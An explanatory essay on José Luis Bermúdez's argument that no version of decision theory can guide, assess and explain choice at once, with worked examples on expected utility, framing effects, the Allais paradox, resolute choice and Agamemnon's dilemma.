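# Bermúdez's Decision Theory and Rationality: can one theory guide, assess and explain choice?

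## What Bermúdez's book asks of decision theory

In *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009), José Luis Bermúdez asks whether decision theory, the formal study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices, can serve as a theory of rationality. Economists have used decision theory to account for the demand for insurance, political scientists to study voter turnout, and legal scholars to study judges' decisions, as Johanna Thoma recounts in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*. People use it to make their own choices, to judge whether somebody else chose rationally, and to explain or predict what somebody does. Bermúdez argues that no single version of the theory can do all three, and that a version must do all three to do any of them properly.

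The book examines expected utility theory, the standard account of choice when the agent does not know how things will turn out.

### Expected utility and the umbrella

An agent *prefers* one option to another when the agent takes it to be the more desirable or choiceworthy of the two. That is the rough definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). *Utility* is a number that measures preference, so that an outcome the agent prefers gets a higher number. *Probability* is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a state of the world is, and theorists usually read it as the agent's degree of belief. To find the *expected utility* of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. For an act $A$ that leads to outcome $O_j$ in state $S_j$, where exactly one of the $m$ states will obtain:

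$$EU(A) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p(S_j)\,u(O_j)$$

The rule is to choose an act for which this sum is highest.

Take someone who is about to go for a walk and wonders whether to carry an umbrella. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the same situation with other numbers.) The walker gives rain a probability of 0.3 and values the possible outcomes as follows:

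| | Rain (0.3) | Sun (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Taking the umbrella scores 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.6. Leaving it scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the walker should leave it. The two acts would tie if the probability of rain rose from 0.3 to one third, and above that the walker should take the umbrella.

These utilities have to measure how far apart the outcomes are, not just rank them. If a soaking is worth −5 instead of 0, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now scores only 5.5, so taking it becomes the better choice. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derived these distances from preferences between lotteries. Suppose the soaking is worth 0 and the dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10. If the walker likes carrying a useless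 umbrella in the sun exactly as much as a lottery with a 60% chance of that walk and a 40% chance of the soaking, then carrying the umbrella in the sun has a utility of 6. The endpoints are arbitrary, but once they are chosen, the walker's preferences between lotteries determine the other utilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved, in 1944, that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two options (completeness). The preferences must not run in a circle (transitivity). For any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst must be as good as the middle one (continuity). And if two lotteries share a prize at the same probability, the shared part must not affect which one the agent prefers (independence). In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that one can recover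 both a utility function and a unique probability function from suitable preferences among ordinary acts. These theorems are a large part of why people use the theory for so many purposes, because they let a theorist infer beliefs and desires from choices as well as choices from beliefs and desires.

### One table, three roles

When the walker fills in the table from their own beliefs and desires, calculates 7 against 6.6 and sets off without the umbrella, they are using the theory in its *guiding role*. Lara Buchak (2009), in a review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, describes this as working out which of the acts one believes to be available is best, given one's own beliefs and desires.

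Somebody else might ask whether the walker chose rationally. This is the *assessing role*, which Bermúdez calls "normative", and it covers much more than checking the arithmetic. The assessor also asks whether 0.3 was a reasonable probability, given the forecast. If the evidence supported 0.4, then taking the umbrella scores 6.8 and leaving it scores 6, so a walker who calculated flawlessly from 0.3 still went wrong. Other questions are whether the utilities give too little weight to getting soaked, and whether the walker failed to consider a light raincoat. On Buchak's account of the book, the assessor asks whether the agent identified all the available acts, ranked the outcomes acceptably and judged correctly how the acts relate to the outcomes.

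Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives assessment a narrower scope than Bermúdez does. It treats guiding oneself and judging others as two ways of taking a single norm, and leaves the reasonableness of the agent's probabilities and utilities as a further question. Bermúdez's wider definition matters later, because the more an assessor may criticise, the more easily assessment can draw on things the agent could not have used in deciding.

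Even on a narrow definition, a theory can be suited to assessing choices but not to guiding them. Thoma points out that an act can count as rational even if the agent never calculated anything. A walker who leaves the umbrella behind out of habit has still picked the act with the higher score. And if most people are bad at estimating expected utilities and do better with rules of thumb, expected utility theory could be a good standard of assessment but a poor guide.

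An observer who wants to know why the walker left the umbrella sees only the choice, not the table. In the *explaining role* the observer assumes that the walker is at least roughly rational and works backwards from the choice. Given the four utilities, the observer can infer that the walker put the chance of rain at no more than one third. Given instead the probability of 0.3 and the other three utilities, the observer can infer that the walker valued a soaking at no less than about −1.3. But the observer cannot work out both the belief and the desire from one choice. Ramsey got round this, as Buchak's chapter explains, by asking about many hypothetical choices, starting with bets that offer the same prize. If someone wants the prize, does not care for its own sake how the coin lands, and would rather win on heads than on tails, the observer can conclude, without knowing how much they value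 the prize, that they think heads more likely.

Explanation of this kind also draws on a whole pattern of choices. If someone who generally carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 50% or more leaves it at home one day under a black sky, they were probably careless, and nobody would conclude that they had come to enjoy getting wet. Bermúdez treats explanation and prediction as one role. Buchak separates them because economists who only want a good forecast need not assume that the numbers in their models represent anyone's beliefs or desires.

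### Why the formalism is not enough

The walker, the assessor and the observer used the same table, but they shared only its mathematics, which is not by itself a theory anyone can apply. Buchak calls the shared part *core decision theory*. It consists of a probability function, a utility function and axioms about preference which together imply that the value of an act is its expected utility. A *supplemented decision theory* is made by interpreting or defining the core's terms, adding principles to it, or even removing something from it.

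The 8 in the table is a utility, and there are different views of what utility measures. Jeremy Bentham and the classical utilitarians took it to measure pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today take it to measure the agent's preferences. John Broome takes it to measure objective betterness, in which case the 8 records how good it is to be dry under an umbrella in the rain, whatever the walker thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nothing in the formalism forces a choice among such readings. The same is true of the 0.3, which could be the walker's confidence, an objective chance, or the confidence that the evidence warrants.

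How one interprets probabilities affects what one can use the theory for. A walker cannot use an objective chance to decide what to do if nobody knows what that chance is. And an assessor who takes 0.3 to be whatever degree of belief the walker happened to have has no grounds for objecting to it.

Decision theory also needs a principle that limits how finely outcomes may be divided, and the core does not include one. Thoma considers an agent who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. Transitivity rules out this circle, but a defender of the agent can reply that "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" are different outcomes, which removes the circle. If that reply is always available, nobody can violate transitivity, and the axiom is useless for guiding or criticising anyone.

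Bermúdez identifies three challenges that decision theory does not meet on its own: how to understand utility and preference, how finely to individuate outcomes, and how choice at one time should constrain choice at another. Each set of answers supplements the theory differently.

### The two claims

It is easy to run Bermúdez's two main claims together, and they need separate defences.

One of the book's claims is that no supplemented decision theory can guide, assess and explain choice at once. Buchak reads the book as showing something stronger, that no set of answers to all the challenges suits even two of these roles. Most users of decision theory could accept this incompatibility on its own. An economist could use one version for forecasting and a philosopher another for criticism, and neither would have to give up anything.

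The other claim is that the three roles are inseparable. According to the publisher's summary of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, no theory of rationality can play one role without playing the other two. This claim alone doesn't count against decision theory either, because it would be no objection to a version that filled all three roles.

If some version of decision theory guides choice, then by inseparability it must also assess and explain choice. But by incompatibility, no version does all three. So no version guides choice, and the same reasoning shows that none assesses or explains it. Bermúdez concludes that we should not look to decision theory for a theory of rationality. On this view, the theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage remain true, but an account of rational choice cannot rest on them. Resisting this conclusion requires rejecting one of the two claims. Buchak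 finds the case for incompatibility mostly convincing but doubts inseparability.

### What Tversky and Kahneman had already concluded

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1986) had argued for part of this pessimism more than twenty years before the book came out. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, they claimed that no theory could be both a correct standard for choice and an accurate description of how people choose. Their argument relies on the *invariance principle*, also known as extensionality, which is the requirement that redescribing an option should not change how anyone values it.

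People readily break this principle. In one experiment, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 surgery patients, 90 live through the operation and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 radiation patients live through the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the equivalent death rates. In the survival version 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the mortality version, and the wording affected experienced physicians no less than clinic patients.

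In another experiment, respondents made two decisions. Offered a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of winning $1,000, 84% took the sure gain. Offered a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000, 87% took the gamble. Most respondents (73%) made both choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined gambles side by side, respondents always picked the better one.

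Other theorists had responded to earlier departures from expected utility by weakening an axiom, so that one theory could still be both normative and descriptive. Tversky and Kahneman argued that this cannot work for invariance. Violations are so widespread that a descriptive theory has to allow them, but a normative theory must forbid them, so the "dream" of a theory acceptable on both counts "appears unrealizable". The experiments support the descriptive claim well, but the normative claim, which Bermúdez later disputed, rests mostly on the observation that everyone accepts invariance. Tversky and Kahneman proposed separating the two kinds of analysis. Expected utility theory could remain the normative theory, and prospect theory, their own model of choice under risk, could describe what people do.

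Tversky and Kahneman contrast a standard for choice with a description of it. Bermúdez adds a role by also separating the agent who must decide from the critic who judges the decision, and finds conflicts between those two. These conflicts don't depend on people making mistakes. If everyone obeyed invariance, Tversky and Kahneman's conflict would disappear, but the questions of what utility measures and how plans bind later choices would remain. In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* (2010), Bermúdez argues that making room in the theory for resoluteness and commitment brings its assessing role into conflict with its guiding role.

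Bermúdez's largest addition is the claim that guiding, assessing and explaining choice are inseparable, which rules out Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 remedy. In their view, the lung cancer results do not change the standard of rational choice. If Bermúdez is right, a version of the theory that cannot explain why the respondents switched treatments cannot be used to judge the switch irrational either.

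## Bermúdez's case that no version fills all three roles

In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Bermúdez argues by elimination that no version of decision theory can fill all three roles. For each of the three challenges, he considers the main ways of supplementing the core theory and asks which roles the resulting version could play. To fill a role, a version must answer all three challenges in a way that works for that role, so one failed answer rules it out.

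### What utility measures

On the operational reading, popular among economists, utility only measures preference, and what people choose reveals what they prefer, with no gap between the two. This version can guide choice up to a point, because it requires people's preferences to be consistent. For example, a walker who notices that they take an umbrella over a raincoat, a raincoat over nothing, and nothing over an umbrella has reason to revise at least one of those preferences.

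It does worse as a standard of assessment because, as Buchak reports the argument, it cannot restrict choices in novel situations. Suppose a shop offers the walker a poncho, and they have never chosen for or against one. Whether they buy it or walk out, they count as having done what they preferred. But a new situation can involve familiar outcomes. Once an observer has measured the walker's utilities for four outcomes, expected utility theory does settle how the walker should choose between new gambles on those four. Even then, if the walker chooses differently, an assessor who equates preference with choice cannot tell a mistake from a change of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the completeness axiom holds automatically if preferences merely represent choices and the agent has to choose something.

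The operational reading fails to explain choices for a similar reason. If preferring to leave the umbrella just consists in leaving it, the preference cannot have caused the walker to leave it. An observer can still make limited predictions by extrapolating from past choices.

One repair is to allow that choices don't always match preferences. On the "considered preference" view, a choice reveals a preference only when it agrees with what the agent says they prefer. Suppose a walker says they would rather carry the umbrella and then leaves it behind. Bermúdez objects that the walker must now decide whether to endorse their words or their choice. That decision requires considered preferences about the two options, and these can conflict in the same way. For example, the walker might say that their words should count and yet keep acting on habit. Bermúdez concludes that this regress prevents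 the theory from guiding or assessing choice. The regress could stop if words and actions happened to agree at the second step, but nothing in the theory ensures that they will, and the people who most need guidance are those whose words and choices conflict.

A more drastic proposal is to give up the operational reading and let utility measure how good outcomes are. If a student is choosing between careers in law and music, and music would in fact be the better life, then music gets the higher utility whatever the student thinks or has chosen before. An assessor can therefore criticise the choice even if the student is facing it for the first time. Bermúdez regards this as the only account of utility that suits the assessing role. It also helps justify some of the axioms. Broome, for example, argues that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", so on this reading it needs no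 separate defence.

But the student can consult only their own beliefs about which career is better. If they enrol in law school even though music is better, an observer has to cite their belief that law is better to explain the choice. So objective goodness can neither guide the choice nor explain it.

Bermúdez argues that replacing goodness with the agent's own view of what is good brings back the problems of operational utility. This seems right for assessment, since the student's past judgements restrict a novel judgement no more than past choices would. It is less convincing for explanation, because a judgement in favour of law, unlike a pattern of choices, could have led the student to enrol. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists already treat preference as a judgement that explains choice.

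### When two descriptions count as one outcome

Whatever utility measures, a theorist also has to say which things have utilities. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that even someone who wants to infer preferences directly from choices must first decide how to convert the concrete acts open to an agent into the objects the formalism works with, and the acts themselves don't determine how to do this.

The best-known illustration is a disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read descriptions of the programmes' outcomes in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 read descriptions in terms of deaths.

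| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody: 28% |
| Deaths | 400 deaths: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance of no deaths, 2/3 chance of 600 deaths: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive then 400 die, so the two certain options are the same, and so are the two gambles. Let 600 survivors have a utility of 1, no survivors a utility of 0, and 200 survivors a utility of $s$. The gamble's expected utility is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the certain option if $s$ is above 1/3 and the gamble if $s$ is below 1/3. No value of $s$ gives both majority choices. Different students answered the two versions, so the experiment does not show that any individual chose inconsistently. But if the groups were alike, the 50-point gap means that at least half of the students would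 have chosen differently if they had read the other version.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch by the starting point from which people measure outcomes, and their explanation works only because that starting point depends on the wording. Students who read about lives saved start from 600 deaths and count gains, while students who read about deaths start from no deaths and count losses. In both directions, each additional life makes less difference than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people is then worth about 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 about 8.2, so students prefer the certain option. Among losses, 400 certain deaths come to −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to about −16.3, so they prefer the gamble.

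The philosopher Frederic Schick gives an example that involves no gamble. A surgeon operating on a heinous murderer assigns different utilities to "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives", though both describe the same event. The surgeon could do this while knowing that the descriptions are equivalent, whereas the students may have overlooked the equivalence of the programmes.

Bermúdez considers several principles for when a rational person should treat two descriptions as different options in deliberation, and grants that people could use any of them to guide their choices. The difficulty is finding one that serves both assessment and explanation.

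Under the invariance principle, two options are different only if they are not materially equivalent, meaning roughly that one could come about without the other. Someone could follow the principle by translating every option into a standard form before choosing, such as the number of survivors out of 600. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) call this form a canonical representation and observe that people don't construct one spontaneously. The principle gives an assessor a clear standard, by which both the switch in the disease problem and the surgeon's two utilities are mistakes. But an observer who records only that a programme leaves 200 survivors for certain cannot predict whether most people will choose it, or explain why those who chose it did so.

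Bermúdez allows for a softer version, in which equivalent options may count as different if the agent cannot recognise the equivalence. This doesn't help much with either case. Bermúdez notes in *Against extensionality* (2022) that people in the classic framing experiments typically back-pedal once somebody points out the framing effect, so they were able to recognise the equivalence. The surgeon could know of it from the start.

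Schick proposes adding a third element, *understandings*, to beliefs and desires. An understanding is how an agent sees an outcome, together with the motivating force the outcome has when seen that way. Saving the man motivates the surgeon differently depending on whether the surgeon sees him as a patient or as a murderer. This lets an observer explain the surgeon's hesitation, which the invariance principle leaves unexplained.

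Dropping invariance, as Schick's theory does, creates two problems for an assessor. First, Bermúdez argues that invariance follows from the expected utility principle, so anyone who drops invariance also drops the axioms that ordinarily give expected utility theory its authority. The calculation in the disease problem, for example, assumed invariance by giving 200 survivors a single utility $s$. Second, Schick's theory has no standard for which understandings are good. If a surgeon saw every patient as an inconvenience, an assessor would have to go outside the theory to object.

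Broome's alternative, *individuation by justifiers*, distinguishes more outcomes rather than more ways of seeing the same outcome. It treats two outcomes as distinct only when some difference between them could justify preferring one to the other. This is meant to allow reasonable distinctions while preventing people from redescribing outcomes until no preference violates any axiom.

The Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about risk, shows what is at stake. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the prize depends on which of these options they chose beforehand:

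| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. Within each pair, tickets 35–100 pay the same under both options, so by the independence axiom they should not affect the choice. Without those tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D, so anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C. A defender of the common pattern can reply that winning nothing is worse under A than under C, because under A the person could have had $2,400 for certain and will regret not choosing it. If that regret makes it rational to prefer one way of winning nothing to the other, then the two are different outcomes under Broome's principle, and the common preferences no longer violate the axiom.

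Bermúdez argues that this proposal is circular. To judge whether the common pattern is rational, an assessor has to know whether the table contains one "$0" outcome or two. Broome's principle makes that depend on whether it can be rational to prefer one to the other. But the assessor wanted decision theory to find out which preferences are rational, and cannot apply the principle without already having a complete theory of which ones are.

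Bermúdez grants that Broome's version can explain choice. This seems generous, since people also have preferences that nothing could justify, and an observer who applied the principle strictly would have to treat the outcomes they prefer and the alternatives as identical.

Here Bermúdez's argument overlaps with the one Tversky and Kahneman made in 1986, and it does not depend on the details of these proposals. Whenever people should treat two descriptions as one outcome but don't, an assessor needs a decision table with one outcome and an observer needs a table with two.

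### Keeping to a plan

The remaining challenge concerns preferences that change between planning and acting. Buchak's example is someone who would like to go to a bar without drinking, but knows that they will want to drink once they are around alcohol. Here are some illustrative utilities, to compare only within each column:

| Outcome | Utility at home | Utility at the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Go and stay sober | 10 | 6 |
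| Stay at home | 7 | no longer available |
| Go and drink | 2 | 9 |

Someone who never looks ahead will go to the bar for the sake of the 10, then drink because 9 is more than 6. They end up with the outcome they ranked last when they set out. Bermúdez calls this *myopic choice* in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality* (2018). It fits a standard assumption, the time separability of preferences, on which a rational agent considers only the utilities they have at the moment of choice. Earlier utilities matter only if the present ones reflect them.

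A *sophisticated* chooser also acts on present utilities, but with a forecast of their later choice. At home, they see that they would drink at the bar, so they rule out "go and stay sober" as infeasible. Going is then worth 2 and staying at home is worth 7, so they stay at home. If they are unsure, and give themselves a probability $q$ of drinking, going is worth

$$10(1-q) + 2q = 10 - 8q$$

which is more than 7 only if $q$ is below 0.375. They could also look for a way to bind themselves. Bermúdez's examples of precommitment include agreeing to forfeit money for missing a workout. If some arrangement guarantees a sober evening at the bar at a cost of $\delta$, it is worth $10 - \delta$, and it beats staying at home as long as it costs less than 3.

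This guidance is clear, but a sophisticated chooser lets present preferences override future ones even when the future ones ought to prevail. Bermúdez constructs examples of this kind. Someone might, for instance, be determined never to forgive a brother but expect to soften on seeing him. They would most like to visit without forgiving him, and would rather stay away than visit and forgive. With the same numbers as the drinker, they stay away, although an assessor might well think the later preference is better. Because sophisticated choice is not always rational, a principle describing sophisticated choosers will not predict what all rational agents do.

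That suggests separating rational changes of preference from irrational ones. The drinker could then guard against tomorrow's craving, while the estranged sibling would give way to tomorrow's forgiveness. Bermúdez rejects this strategy too, for both assessment and explanation. The two cases have identical utilities, so the difference between a temptation and a change of heart has to come from outside the utility table.

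A drinker who is a *resolute* chooser goes to the bar and stays sober because that was the plan. By the utilities the drinker had at home, this is the best outcome, since the drinker neither misses the evening nor has to precommit. An assessor considering the whole evening can say that the drinker did well to keep to the plan and would have done badly to abandon it. An observer can explain why the drinker orders water by citing the decision made hours earlier. Both the assessor and the observer treat the drinker as one agent over time.

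The drinker at the bar is in a different position. If their present preferences give the plan some weight, say by adding 4 to the value of staying sober, then staying sober is worth 10 and drinking is worth 9. A drinker who stays sober is then simply doing what they most want, which involves no resoluteness. If their present preferences give the plan no weight, staying sober is worth 6, and it is hard to see what could move them to choose it. Bermúdez raises the same puzzle about a designated driver who turns down a drink. If their desire to be the driver is stronger than their desire to drink, it is unclear how declining counts as self-control. A truly resolute chooser violates time separability, and so does not maximise expected utility.

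In the 2010 paper *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, Bermúdez describes this as a clash of perspectives. Resolute choice seems normatively compelling from one perspective but would have to guide action from another. In the example, the plan looks authoritative to the person at home and to anyone who reviews the evening afterwards. But the person has to act on it at the bar, when the preference behind it is in the past.

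### How each pair of roles comes apart

The table sets out these verdicts. Considered preference has an "open" entry because the regress argument leaves the explaining role untouched.

| Challenge | Proposal | Guiding | Assessing | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Operational utility | Partly | No | No |
| Utility | Considered preference | No | No | Open |
| Utility | Objective goodness | No | Yes | No |
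| Outcomes | Invariance principle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outcomes | Schick's understandings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outcomes | Broome's justifiers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time | Sophisticated choice | Yes | No | No |
| Time | Rational preference change | Yes | No | No |
| Time | Resolute choice | No | Yes | Yes |

No proposal about utility serves two of the three roles, so no version of the theory can fill any two. A better account of utility would not solve the problem, because no proposal about time serves guidance together with either of the other roles, and no proposal about outcomes serves both assessment and explanation.

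An argument by elimination rules out only the proposals it considers, but Buchak finds a pattern in the failures that gives some reason to expect new proposals to fail as well. To guide a choice, a theory can use only what the agent can reason from at the time. To assess a choice, it needs standards that hold whether or not the agent accepts them or knows how to apply them, such as how good an outcome really is. To explain a choice, it has to cite what moved the agent, which is why explanation conflicts with assessment over the surgeon's two descriptions. Explanation also conflicts with guidance, because predicting choices in new situations requires facts that the agent cannot yet draw on. Guidance and assessment conflict, though, only if assessors can fault agents for not considering what they had no way of considering. Judging agents only on how they use the facts they have would let some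 versions serve both roles, as Buchak notes, but it would also weaken the standard of assessment.

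## The reviewers' case for separate theories, and Bermúdez's later view

If each version of decision theory suits at most one role, it is natural to keep several versions and use each for what it does well. Bermúdez rules this out by claiming that the roles are inseparable, but Buchak disputes that claim.

### Why Bermúdez thinks the roles stand or fall together

Bermúdez starts from assessment. If a version of decision theory has normative force, people ought to make their judgements of probability and value fit its axioms. As Buchak reports the argument, this is because people deliberate from those judgements. Someone who thinks rain is 30% likely and dry weather 80% likely is in trouble because they will use both numbers to decide whether to take an umbrella. If nobody reasoned from probabilities, it is hard to see what would be wrong with incoherent ones. So a theory that cannot guide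 deliberation cannot provide a standard for assessing the choices that result.

The step from guiding choice to explaining it relies on the *belief-desire law*, the principle of common-sense psychology that people generally act in the way that seems best to satisfy their desires, given their beliefs. Decision theory is useful in deliberation because it makes the ordinary notions of belief and desire precise. But people also use those notions to explain one another's actions, for example by saying that someone went to the kitchen because they wanted coffee and thought there was some there. If the law is true, a theory that works out what is best given an agent's beliefs and desires should also explain and predict what rational agents do.

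These two steps run from assessing to guiding to explaining, so on their own they don't rule out a theory that only explains. Bermúdez also needs a step from explaining back to one of the other roles. One can reconstruct it from his account of explanation, on which an observer assigns beliefs and desires by assuming that the agent makes sense. Nobody would explain why the walker left the umbrella behind by saying that they expected a downpour and badly wanted to stay dry. So anyone who explains choices already relies on some standard of rationality, but a low one. Ruling out motives that plainly conflict with the action requires much less than judging whether someone overlooked an option or misread the forecast, so this reconstructed step looks like the weakest of the three.

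### Buchak's two ways out

Bermúdez's conclusion requires that the tasks of guiding, assessing and explaining choice be both incompatible and inseparable. Both claims can be true, but Buchak worries that Bermúdez's reasons for one undermine his reasons for the other.

Guiding a choice differs from assessing it because assessors can use facts that the agent cannot, such as how good an outcome really is. An assessor can fault the walker for never thinking of a light raincoat, even though the walker could not have weighed an option that never occurred to them. If assessment gets all its authority from guiding deliberation, it is unclear why this criticism has any force.

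Buchak's preferred solution is to accept that a theory can assess choices without being able to guide them. Bermúdez can still be right that beliefs and desires should be coherent because people deliberate from them. How someone sets up a problem also matters, because a bad set-up can keep them from the correct act. But on his account the agent cannot use decision theory to deliberate about the set-up, so it doesn't follow that a theory may criticise a set-up only to the extent that it could have guided the agent in choosing one.

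The other solution keeps assessment tied to guidance and lets assessors criticise only what agents do with the facts available to them. The walker then passes the assessment. Overlooking the raincoat may still be a fault, but Buchak suggests that it could be a different fault from decision-theoretic irrationality. We might call it carelessness or a lack of imagination.

Bermúdez could reply to the first proposal that criticism guides people over the long run. (This reply is a reconstruction, as are the later ones introduced with "could".) The walker cannot act on the raincoat they forgot, but they can learn to look for alternatives next time. This reply works well for overlooked options and carelessly assigned probabilities, but it does little for the student choosing between law and music. Told to "choose the career that is really better", the student can only consult the same beliefs as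 before. Yet objective goodness was the only account of utility that Bermúdez thought fit for assessment. The reply therefore defends inseparability only where assessment and guidance were already close.

Buchak also takes a counterexample from the book itself. If a theory can serve one role only to the extent that it serves the others, then failing in one role should make it worse at the others. But Bermúdez says that adding Schick's understandings leaves an assessor without a standard, even though the agent can still use the theory to decide. In several other cases, he also judges that a theory succeeds in one role and fails in another. For example, sophisticated choice guides the drinker who stays at home but fails as a general standard of assessment.

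Bermúdez could answer that understandings deal with only one of the three challenges, and that a theory fills the guiding role only when it meets all of them. This is a fair defence of the claim that no *complete* theory fills one role alone, but the individual cases would still not support the stronger claim that success in one role varies with success in the others. He could instead withdraw the favourable verdict and say that understandings only seemed to guide choice. But a surgeon who sees the man on the table as a patient, and operates for that reason, has reasoned to a choice from their own beliefs and desires. To deny that this is guidance, Bermúdez would need a reason other than the inseparability claim, which the counterexample puts in doubt.

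### From guidance to prediction

Buchak thinks a similar problem affects the link between guidance and explanation. To predict what someone will do in new circumstances, an observer has to assume something about how they will choose, while the person deciding may need to regard that choice as still open. The observer and the person deciding both use the notions of belief and desire, but build different assumptions into them. A theory could therefore be a good guide and still fail to explain novel choices, or choices by people whose preferences change over time.

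Another, simpler difficulty is that knowing someone maximises expected utility doesn't reveal their utilities. An observer might know that the walker maximises, that they put the chance of rain at 0.3, and how they rank the four outcomes, and still be unable to predict whether they will take the umbrella, because that depends on how much worse they consider a soaking than the other outcomes. The belief-desire law doesn't help, because it connects desires to actions without specifying what the desires are.

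Bermúdez could say that this is too much to expect of a theory. Newton's law of gravitation doesn't specify the planets' masses, but astronomers can measure them and then use the law to predict orbits. Similarly, an observer can measure an agent's utilities from earlier choices. But this requires assumptions about how finely the agent distinguishes outcomes and whether their preferences have stayed the same. Someone choosing between surgery and radiation can deliberate using whichever description of the outcomes comes to mind, but an observer has to know which description that is to predict the choice. So the theory that guides choices can predict them only with additions, as defenders of separate theories would expect.

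The belief-desire law, that people act as seems best to them, is also a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The students in the disease problem presumably did what seemed best to them, although no single set of utilities for numbers of survivors fits the majority choice in both groups.

One way to develop Buchak's preferred proposal is to put a guiding theory inside a broader assessing theory. The guiding theory would identify the best act given the agent's beliefs, desires and known options, and the assessing theory would add standards for those beliefs, desires and options. An assessor could then say without contradiction that the student was right to choose law given what they believed, and that the belief was wrong.

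Resolute choice is a harder test for the nested arrangement. At the bar the drinker prefers to drink, so drinking is rational by the inner theory, but an assessor who favours resolute choice says that the drinker should have stuck to the plan. Bermúdez could object that a theory cannot contain another theory and also contradict it. The theories can still be nested if the assessor concedes that drinking was rational given the drinker's preferences at the bar, and criticises those preferences instead. The assessor must then stop judging the act itself by resoluteness, but anyone who accepts that only present utilities matter has already given up that standard.

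### Agamemnon's two descriptions

In 2022 Bermúdez turned to people who, like Schick's surgeon, know that two descriptions fit a single outcome. He argued that it can be rational for them to value the outcome differently under each. He calls the resulting preferences *quasi-cyclical*. Writing $X \succ Y$ for "the agent prefers X to Y", they have this form:

$$F_1(o) \succ A \succ F_2(o)$$

Here $F_1(o)$ and $F_2(o)$ are two ways of framing the outcome $o$, and the agent knows this.

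His main example comes from Aeschylus. The Greek fleet is on its way to Troy when the wind drops, and a prophet tells its commander, Agamemnon, that the goddess Artemis is displeased and that he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon prefers Following Artemis's Will to Failing his Ships and People, and he prefers Failing his Ships and People to Murdering his Daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

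With ordinary circular preferences, an agent would always rather have something other than what they chose. Bermúdez denies that this is true of Agamemnon, whose preferences are over three framed outcomes in a consistent order. His answer to the objection that only the death itself should matter is that nobody chooses between outcomes free of all description. That is true, but it doesn't show that the description should affect the value. For example, a weather forecast has to use some scale, but people should dress the same way for 10°C as for 50°F.

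Bermúdez's better argument is about reasons. Savage thought his theory applied properly only to "small worlds", in which the agent knows every available act and outcome and has preferences over all of them. Most decisions aren't like that, because people have to work out what their options are and what reasons there are for each. Bermúdez holds that someone who does this well will be sensitive to the full range of reasons, some of which are very hard to notice except under a particular frame. When Agamemnon thinks as a commander about the goddess's orders, he may barely register that he is a father. If he takes both frames seriously, he ends up with both preferences, and Bermúdez concludes that they are rational because the process that produced them is.

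Weisel and Zultan (2022), in one of the commentaries published with the article, object that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over *aspects* of outcomes. Suppose Agamemnon assigns +6 to obeying the goddess, −9 to killing his daughter and −5 to failing the fleet. Considering these aspects separately, he prefers obeying the goddess to failing the fleet, and failing the fleet to killing his daughter. But the sacrifice combines obedience and killing, for a total of −3, while refusing comes to −5, so he chooses the sacrifice. This trade-off is horrible but ordinary, and it involves a single utility for Iphigenia's death.

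Bermúdez does give an answer in his article. He says quasi-cyclical preferences arise when the agent cannot bring the competing considerations under a single scale or a larger frame. In that case Agamemnon has no −3 to use. But if he cannot weigh his duty against his daughter, it is simpler to say that he has no overall preference between sacrificing her and refusing. Sher and McKenzie agree with Bermúdez that framing effects need not be irrational, but they think a critique of completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options, supports this conclusion more firmly. Without an overall preference, a frame could tip Agamemnon's choice without contradicting anything he prefers. This seems the better diagnosis, because in the play he asks which course is worse, as someone without a settled preference would.

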